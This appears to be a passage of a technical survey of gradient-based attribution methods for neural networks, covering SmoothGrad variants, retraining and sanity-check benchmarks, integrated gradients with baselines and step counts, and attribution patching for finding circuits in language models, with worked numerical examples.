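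SmoothGrad does not correct the error that ordinary curvature causes. The gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate, so the increases on one side of the noise cloud cancel the decreases on the other, and the average equals the gradient at the center. For $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at (1, 2), SmoothGrad gives (8, 3) at every noise width. A linear prediction using that gradient gives 18 at (2, 3), where the function's value is 22.

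Averaging over noise also doesn't remove steep slopes in directions off the data. The function $x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$ is linear, so its gradient is (101, −100) at every noisy copy of the input, and the average is too. Independent noise on the two inputs even moves the copies in directions that real data never take. In a language model, adding noise to one activation leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the average is still specific to that prompt.

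In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) wrote SmoothGrad as the original gradient plus a series of higher derivatives multiplied by powers of the noise width $s$. With one input, the first added term is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 f'''(x)$, which is zero for a quadratic. They concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient because no term in the series corresponds to smoothing. This is mistaken, because the full series is the Taylor expansion of the blurred gradient. For the ripple function at width 0.005, the terms alternate in sign and grow to about 300,000 in size, but they sum to 0.00004. The series also assumes a smooth function. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the effect of the blur comes entirely from the kinks.

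### Squares and variances

Two variants combine the noisy gradients differently. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares each one before averaging, and *VarGrad* takes their variance. For any single pixel,

$$E[g^2] = (E[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at a noisy copy. For the ripple function at width 0.005, SmoothGrad gives 1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives 51 and VarGrad gives 50. Averaging absolute values gives 6.4. The positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, so these results are neither the gradient of the blurred function nor the slope of a fitted line. They measure how strongly the output reacts to a pixel in the region around the image, in whichever direction.

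VarGrad gives zero for every input of a linear function, no matter how much that input affects the output. Seo and colleagues proved more generally that the series expansion of VarGrad contains no term for the gradient itself.

The order of squaring and averaging also matters. *SmoothGrad-Squared* can mean the average of the squares, but *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average. For the ripple function, this gives 1 instead of 51. Squaring after averaging loses the sign of a score but otherwise keeps the link to the blurred function.

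### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels that a method ranks highest carry the information a classifier needs. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy drop sharply. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting and averaged the results. For the averaging methods, they used 15 noisy copies of each image.

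Retraining a network on the altered images separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. With 90% of ImageNet pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. On an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, the worst possible ranking of features appeared to work without retraining. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

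The results below are for photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101). The last column comes from the reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% | 37.2% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% | 44.8% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% | 64.6% |
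| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% | 55.0% |

With no pixels removed, accuracy was 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food-101. In the removal test, SmoothGrad did worse than both a random ranking and a single gradient, while its squared variant and VarGrad did far better than everything else.

The last column complicates this, because removing the top 90% of pixels on Birdsnap leaves the bottom 10% of SmoothGrad's ranking, and these support almost the same accuracy as the top 10%. Both come close to the accuracy on full images. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked plain SmoothGrad by signed values, so pixels with large negative scores came last and were kept. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a white ball on a dark background gives a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background gives a negative one, so a negative score can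 mark a pixel on the object as well as a positive score can. They used absolute values in the maps they displayed for photographs, but Hooker and colleagues did not rank pixels by absolute value in this test.

Squaring a single gradient made it only slightly better than random, so the sign does not explain the whole advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared. But Hooker and colleagues did not test squaring after averaging. That test would have shown how much of the gap between SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared comes from the sign.

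*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out another weakness of the benchmark, which is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if a map traces the outline of a bird, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole. Such clues can only raise accuracy, so they may make a good ranking look bad, but they can't explain the very low accuracies of the squared variant and VarGrad. Those two methods do find pixels whose removal destroys the information needed to classify the image. Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove more scattered pixels that neighbouring pixels can replace. Their success therefore partly reflects which pixels are replaceable in the dataset, which is a separate question from how the original network uses those pixels.

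### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

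The gradient changed substantially in both checks, and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially in the label check. Guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map after the weights were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. A map can therefore show the outline of an object even when the filter's weights are random.

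These checks can expose a map that ignores the network, but they can't show that smoothing has improved a map, because the raw gradient passes them too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed in tests where each picture contained several objects and different networks had learned to name different ones. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a method, and a failure may reflect the task as well as the method.

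### The noise width as a filter

Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of a ripple of frequency $k$ by $k$, and the blur multiplies it by $\exp(-k^2s^2/2)$. The product of these two factors is largest at $k = 1/s$ and small for very slow or very fast ripples. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe the combination as a *band-pass filter*, which weakens frequencies outside a band. Frequency here means how fast the output varies as a pixel's value changes, not how fast pixel values vary across the image.

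The width of the noise can change which input looks more important. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, and both inputs are 0. Noise of width 0.001 gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 7.07, so $x_2$ looks more important. Noise of width 0.005 gives scores of 2 and 1, so $x_1$ looks more important. Both results are correct for their widths, so a researcher who adjusts the width until the map looks sensible is choosing the answer that best fits their expectations.

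Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that noise damps high frequencies in averages of squared gradients as well. The ripple function is a counterexample. Its mean squared slope at $x = 0$ falls from 121 without noise to 51 with wide noise, and the ripple still contributes 50 of that 51, however wide the noise becomes. So the filter account fits plain SmoothGrad but doesn't explain why the squared variant does well in tests.

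They propose two ways to avoid an arbitrary width. One chooses the width whose filter best matches the network's mix of frequencies. The other, SpectralLens, averages squared gradients over many widths as well as over the noise. They tested the maps by deleting pixels from the most important down, without retraining, and measuring how high the network's output stayed (lower is better). On ImageNet, SmoothGrad scored 0.179, SmoothGrad-Squared 0.157 and SpectralLens 0.169. SpectralLens did slightly worse than SmoothGrad-Squared but doesn't rely on one width, though someone still has to choose the range of widths. The advantage of squaring is much smaller here than in the retraining benchmark.

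A more direct remedy is to smooth the network itself. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with the ReLU's sharp corner rounded off by different amounts. Across three image datasets, one of them at two resolutions, sharper corners gave grainier gradient maps. This is further evidence that the speckle comes from the function the network computes. They argue that smoothing only the explanation describes a substitute network, leaving an "explanation gap" between the substitute and the real one. They measure the gap by how much the map's typical spatial frequency changes. This shows how much fine detail the smoothing removed, but not whether that detail mattered to a decision. The clean map of a network with rounded ReLUs describes that network itself, but, as with adversarial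 training, it doesn't explain an ordinary network.

### Is a cleaner map a truer one?

Smoothing makes maps more repeatable. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared their maps for the same test images. They took the top 500 pixels in each map and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. Smoothing raised this overlap from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 58 shared pixels out of 500 to about 109. It also raised the overlap between networks of different designs, a ResNet and a Swin transformer, from 0.025 to 0.068.

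An average that keeps the features shared by two networks trained on similar data, and removes each network's quirks, helps us learn about the data. It is less useful for finding out why one network made a particular mistake, since a quirk may be the cause. Ye and Farnia make the same distinction, and show that the smoothed map moves further from the original gradient as the noise gets wider. They call this a loss of fidelity, but the map is less faithful only if the original gradient was the right answer to the question. Even after smoothing, most of the top pixels differ between the two networks' maps.

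People still use SmoothGrad partly because it makes heatmaps look better. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction back to regions of the training images that influenced it. They add SmoothGrad, with 10% noise and 50 copies, to make the heatmaps less noisy and "more visually appealing". This is reasonable for presentation, but it changes what the heatmaps measure.

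SmoothGrad's cleaner map is more accurate for predicting how the score responds to random noise of the chosen width, because no other linear map predicts that response better on average. It is usually less accurate for predicting the effect of a change carefully chosen by an attacker. In the earlier image of rippling values, SmoothGrad with wide noise predicts only about a seventh of the rise in score that an attacker gets by following the gradient. Most people use a saliency map to learn what the network relied on, and tests so far give little support for using plain SmoothGrad this way. The squared variant and VarGrad have done better, but they measure something else.

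The least-squares interpretation also gives us a way to check any particular map. We can add fresh noise to the image, use the map to predict each change in the score, and compare the predictions with the actual changes. If the map explains only a small part of the variation, the network's response across the noisy images is not close to linear, and no set of pixel scores will describe it well.

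## Averaging along a path: integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a *baseline* input, such as a black image, to the input we want to explain. Multiplying each feature's average gradient by its change from the baseline gives scores that add up exactly to the change in output. The method therefore explains a finite difference in output between two inputs that the user must choose. The total depends only on the network and these two inputs, but how it divides among the features also depends on the path between them.

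### Why the scores add up

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input, so the integral is the average slope along the line.

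Let $h(\alpha)$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum over features of distance times slope:

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $h(1) - h(0) = f(x) - f(b)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The scores therefore sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called *completeness*. The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this result if the line crosses them only at isolated points.

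The saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a derivative of 0 at $x = 2$. From $x = 0$ to $x = 2$, its slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. SmoothGrad with noise of width 1 gave an average of only 0.16. Multiplying 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct total change of 1.

A path average also corrects for curvature. For $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$, on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the slopes are $8\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, which average to 4 and 1.5. Multiplying these averages by the input values gives scores of 4 and 3, which add up to 7, the function's value at (1, 2). Multiplying the slopes at (1, 2) by the input values gave 8 and 6, twice the correct total. However, removing each input alone lowers the function by 7 and 6, and the scores of 8 and 6 are much closer to these effects than 4 and 3 are. The path scores account only for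 removing both inputs together, because both change along the line.

Scores can also be useless even when they add up to the correct total. The function $x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$ has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging it along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 101 and −100. They sum to the correct total of 1, but the averaging hasn't removed the steep slopes in directions in which the data never vary.

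### One total, many divisions

Sarpong and Commey use the product $f = x_1x_2$ to show that two sets of scores can differ without either being wrong. The input is (1, 1), and the total to divide is 1 in every row of this table.

| Baseline | Route to (1, 1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ moves first | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | $x_2$ moves first | 1 | 0 |
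| (1, 0) | Straight line | 0 | 1 |

When $x_1$ moves first, $x_2$ is still 0, so the output doesn't change and $x_1$ gets no credit. Then $x_2$ moves while $x_1$ is 1 and gets all the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_2$ also gets all the credit, because only $x_2$ moves. The total credit depends only on the function and the two endpoints, but nothing in the function makes a split of 0.5 each more correct than 0 and 1.

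Any smooth path between the same endpoints gives complete scores, so choosing the straight line needs an argument. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justified it by symmetry. Suppose swapping two features never changes the output, and both have equal values at the baseline and at the input. They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives such features equal scores. Economists had already used the same formula, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

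Averages over several paths can be symmetric too. The Shapley–Shubik method switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over every possible order. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it gives each feature 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the full 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

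Later work found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) replaced those claims with four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Such theorems help in choosing a rule for sharing credit, but they don't show that the resulting scores predict what happens when part of the input changes. Impossibility theorems limit how well any attribution method can predict this.

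### Choosing a baseline

The baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the picture doesn't change along the path, so its score is exactly zero. If a classifier recognises pandas partly by their black ears, integrated gradients can't give those pixels any credit.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. They also wanted the baseline to contain no signal, because a score near zero isn't enough. An attacker can slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", but the altered picture would be a poor baseline. For text, they set every token's embedding (its starting vector) to zero, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input to a text network.

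*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it is valid, meaning that the model was trained on, or explicitly regularized for, the altered states that define the attribution. Ordinary language models fail this condition for almost the whole line, since their training contains no prompts in which every word's embedding is scaled down to 30%. The outputs along the line still show how the model behaves there, but that may have little to do with how it handles real text.

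We can narrow the comparison by changing only part of the input. In an experiment on models that take both images and text, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps the prompt's formatting tokens but replaces the user's text with a padding token and the picture with a black image. The scores then reflect only the effect of the user's content, and the formatting tokens score zero because they are the same at both ends of the path.

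*Expected gradients*, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Erion and colleagues, averages the scores over baselines drawn from the data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = E_{b,\alpha}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\right].$$

The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. In the product example, drawing (0, 0) half the time and (1, 0) the other half gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging over baselines avoids having to pick one, but it makes the scores depend on the dataset. The scores also account for the difference from an average output, which may not be the output for any particular input. A panda's black ears can now get credit, because those pixels are not black in most of the baselines.

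The averaging takes a lot of computation. *XU-RS* (2026) compares a language-model prompt with 128 references and uses 512 points on most of the lines and 2,048 on five. That makes 73,216 gradient evaluations, excluding preliminary calculations and checks.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the line between one starting point and the input. If every point on the line is equally likely, this amounts to multiplying the gradient at each point by $\alpha$, so gradients close to the input count most. For the saturated function, the score falls from 1 to 0.25, because half of the sampled baselines already have an output of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether we want to compare the input with the starting point alone or with points all along the line.

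### Flat stretches along the path

Integrated gradients gets the right total for a saturated function because it includes the steep part of the path. It also includes the flat part, and Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They used 2,500 ImageNet pictures and three image classifiers, with 200 points on each path. They split each path where the correct class's score had completed 90% of its rise, and computed attributions separately for the parts before and after the split.

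By completeness, the late attributions add up to only 10% of the change in output, but individually they are larger than the early ones. The table compares the sizes of the two sets, measured as the square root of the sum of squared scores. The last three columns give the results of a removal test, where higher is better.

| Network | Share of path before the cut | Late size ÷ early size | Early only | Whole path | Late only |
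|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

A flat output only means that the slopes, each multiplied by the distance its pixel moves, add up to about zero. Individual slopes can still be large and cancel each other, as 101 and −100 nearly do in the toy function. Gradients in the flat stretch were smaller than in the steep one but well above zero, and the flat stretch was usually longer. Moving the cut to 99% of the rise didn't remove the effect. The late part was still 1.6 times the size of the early part for Inception-v3 and about equal to it for ResNet-50, though smaller for VGG-19. For all three networks, the full attribution map resembled the late map more than the early one.

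Miglani and colleagues ran the removal test by deleting pixels in order of their scores, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measuring the area between the two curves of the network's output. Using only the early stretch improved on the whole path by 10% to 17%. The early maps also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the picture. The networks weren't retrained on the altered pictures, so unfamiliar images may have affected the results, although this problem applied to all three maps.

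Cutting off the path is crude because it gives some gradients full weight and others none. Walker and colleagues' *integrated decision gradients* method instead multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point on the path. In their ImageNet tests, which deleted or restored pixels, it did better than ordinary integrated gradients, the 90% cut and two methods with curved paths.

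The weighting gives up completeness. With the extra factor, the scores sum to

$$\int_0^1 h'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha,$$

which is 2 for the saturated function, where the output changes by 1. A square is never negative, so the signs can come out wrong as well. If $f(x) = 1 - x$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1 but the score is +1. Walker and colleagues say their method keeps the properties of integrated gradients when the output never decreases along the path, but the saturated function never decreases and its total is still wrong. The scores may be a good ranking of pixels, but we shouldn't read them as shares of the output.

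Other methods use paths that aren't straight but keep completeness, so each still divides among the features the full change in output from its baseline to the picture. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several of them. Guided integrated gradients moves the features with small gradients first, to avoid regions that contribute noise. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred picture and sharpens it. Manifold methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate pictures realistic. This directly addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the division of credit then also depends on the generative model. Spectral integrated gradients brings in the picture's most important structural components first. Two methods with the same baseline can divide the same total differently, and starting from a blurred picture also changes the total.

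### How many steps the sum needs

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at $m$ points on the line, which takes one gradient computation per point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error from replacing the integral with a sum. Each step contributes half its squared length times the rate at which the quantity being integrated changes there. With equal steps, doubling their number halves the bound. Placing more of the points where that quantity changes quickly also lowers the bound, without extra computation.

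Averaging over too few points can give a badly wrong result. The ripple function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ rises by 1.008 between 0 and 1, but averaging its derivative at twenty evenly spaced points gives −0.66, because the ripple happens to be falling at most of them. Fifty points give 1.08.

The usual check is to add up the scores and compare the result with the actual change in output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral for the total. But errors in individual scores can cancel. Take a function with two inputs, where the ripple is added for one and subtracted for the other:

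$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000x_1) - 0.01\sin(1000x_2).$$

Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the correct scores are 1.008 and 0.992. Averaging the derivatives at 20 points gives −0.66 and 2.66 instead. These scores are wrong, but they pass the check because they add up to exactly 2.

The individual scores are therefore worth checking too. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, also measures the correlation between the scores from $m$ steps and from $2m$ steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to 16,384 routes through an image network. The total was already within 1% at the smallest number of steps. To judge the ranking, the researchers compared the top routes with those from 512 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

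Language models seem to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the error in the total improved little beyond about 500 steps. A Qwen model converged more slowly and less regularly, and the researchers used 1,000 steps for it. Many applications use far fewer. For example, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8.

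### Tests on language models

Early evidence for integrated gradients came mostly from examples. In one, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan noticed that several atoms in a molecule got identical scores although they had different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. The scores helped uncover a real flaw, but that doesn't establish whether they are generally better than scores from a single gradient, which take a fraction of the time to compute.

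Recent comparisons on language models mostly find no advantage for integrated gradients. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and of a translation. They set the embeddings of the 5%, 10% and 20% highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, integrated gradients was clearly worse than a single gradient multiplied by the input in six, practically equal in five and better in one.

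The result depends on what replaces the removed tokens. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of zeros, integrated gradients was worse in the four Llama comparisons and practically equal in the other eight. They suspect that *attention sinks*, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content, distort the gradients near the zero baseline.

Huang and Chan used a gentler test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). They masked tokens at random, with probabilities based on the attribution scores, and kept the same expected share of the text for every attribution method. On Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, the average results of integrated gradients and the plain gradient differed by less than 0.02 in either direction. For the two smaller models, integrated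 gradients took about ten times as long as the plain gradient. On the 70-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random scores at finding the tokens whose removal changed the output most.

Both comparisons may underestimate the method because they used few steps. Liu and colleagues used 20 and Huang and Chan used 16, whereas in the convergence test Llama and Mistral models needed about 500 and a Qwen model needed more. Liu and colleagues also ranked tokens by the length of their score vectors, which ignores signs and no longer satisfies completeness. Repeating the comparisons with converged integrals would show how much of the poor performance comes from the approximation.

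More steps might not fix it. The line from a zero baseline scales up all the tokens together, so most of its gradients come from prompts in which every token is scaled down. A removal test deletes a few tokens and leaves the others at full strength. In the example $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$, slope times value was closer than the path scores to the effect of removing one input, even though its scores summed to twice the correct total. A single gradient may likewise better predict the effect of deleting a few words, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference in output between the full prompt and the zero baseline.

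In a safety application of integrated gradients, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the words that lead Phi-3 language models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It applies the method, with a zero baseline and 50 steps, to the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment". A high score means that a word accounts for a large share of the change in this difference as the input goes from a string of zero vectors to the full prompt, but the model might not change its answer if someone rewrote that word. To find out, we would have to run the model on the rewritten prompt, or estimate the result by averaging gradients along a path between the original and rewritten prompts.

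## Attribution patching: estimating an internal replacement from a derivative

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each activation it replaces. *Attribution patching*, proposed by Neel Nanda, estimates the effects of all these replacements at once from the derivative at the original input. This allows a search of millions of components, but the estimates have the usual weaknesses of a derivative taken at one point. Researchers have tried to improve the estimates by averaging the derivative along a path to the replacement, by adding a term for curvature, and by measuring the effects of a few replacements directly.

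### Every component from one backward pass

For the earlier prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", we define $M$ as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The method has four steps.

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and store the activation $a_i'$ of every component $i$.
2. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, store its activations $a_i$ and compute $M$.
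3. Run one backward pass from $M$, which gives the gradient of $M$ with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot (a_i' - a_i).$$

The result estimates how much $M$ would change if we replaced $a_i$ alone. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 in the first prompt and 5 in the second, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimate is (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2. A component can also be an *attention head*, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module, or a whole residual-stream vector.

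A backward pass goes through every activation on its way to the input, so it computes all the gradients together. Attribution patching therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Real patching would need a forward pass for each one.

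Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then actually patch the top ones. An estimate that is too high does little harm, because patching the component corrects it. But if an important component has an estimate near zero, nobody may ever check it. Much of the work on improving attribution patching is about these false negatives.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each position it can read from. Each comparison gives a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If we change only one key, its weight is $e^s/(e^s + C)$, where $s$ is its score and $C$ is a constant that depends on the other scores. This is the same as the sigmoid function

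$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = s - \log C.$$

Suppose $z$ is 6 in the original prompt and the replacement key lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 6 is only 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change in $z$, −8, gives an estimate of −0.02, about 45 times too small.

Averaging the slopes along the path handles this well. At the midpoints of five equal segments between 6 and −2, the slopes are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178. Multiplying their mean, 0.111, by the change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.89.

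Kramár and colleagues instead compute exactly the attention weights that result from each replaced query or key, and use the derivative only for the rest of the network. In the example, they would calculate the correct change of −0.88 in the weight and linearize only the weight's effect on the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model that had to name the country a city is in, this fix removed most of the serious false negatives among attention components.

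They found that cancellation also causes false negatives. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the linear approximation overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes an extra backward pass per layer.

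The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Of the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly in one test, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if their effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop also helped less over many pairs of prompts, because a component whose effects cancel in one pair often has a clear effect in another.

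With both fixes, the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it and plain attribution patching on models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, comparing them with search methods that use real patching, such as replacing random groups of components. Attribution patching found the most important components with much less compute, and the attention fix usually reduced the compute further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two inputs were unrelated passages of text, where the replacements change many things at once.

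### Poor estimates that still find circuits

Researchers often use these estimates to look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out a task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the method to edges, the connections between components, and kept those with the largest estimated effects. They compared this *edge attribution patching* with ACDC, an automated search that runs the network with edges patched instead of estimating the effects. On two of the three tasks they tested, edge attribution patching was better at recovering the circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand.

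The estimates themselves were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line's slope was 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because scatter also flattens a fitted line. If we regress the real effects on the estimates, and then the estimates on the real effects, the two slopes multiply to $R^2$. The second slope would therefore be 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, which would suggest that the estimates are half as large as the real effects. Because the two slopes are nearly equal, the estimates and the real effects must be about equally spread out, and the main problem is scatter.

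Some edges did have inflated estimates. When Syed and colleagues moved one edge gradually from its original value to its replacement, the output rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change. The saturated attention weight does the opposite, staying flat at first and then falling steeply. A derivative can err in either direction, so multiplying all the estimates by a constant wouldn't correct the errors.

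Inaccurate estimates can still find a circuit if they rank the important edges near the top. But overlap with a circuit that people found by hand is a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone, stopping where the model should continue with "Mary". They took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit. When they replaced the values on every edge outside it with values from another prompt, the model lost the behaviour completely.

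### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their method, *EAP-IG*, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and averages:

$$\hat\Delta_{uv} = (a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the original and the other prompt, $a_u$ is the output of the edge's earlier component, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the later component's input. They used five steps, which take about five times as long as computing a single gradient.

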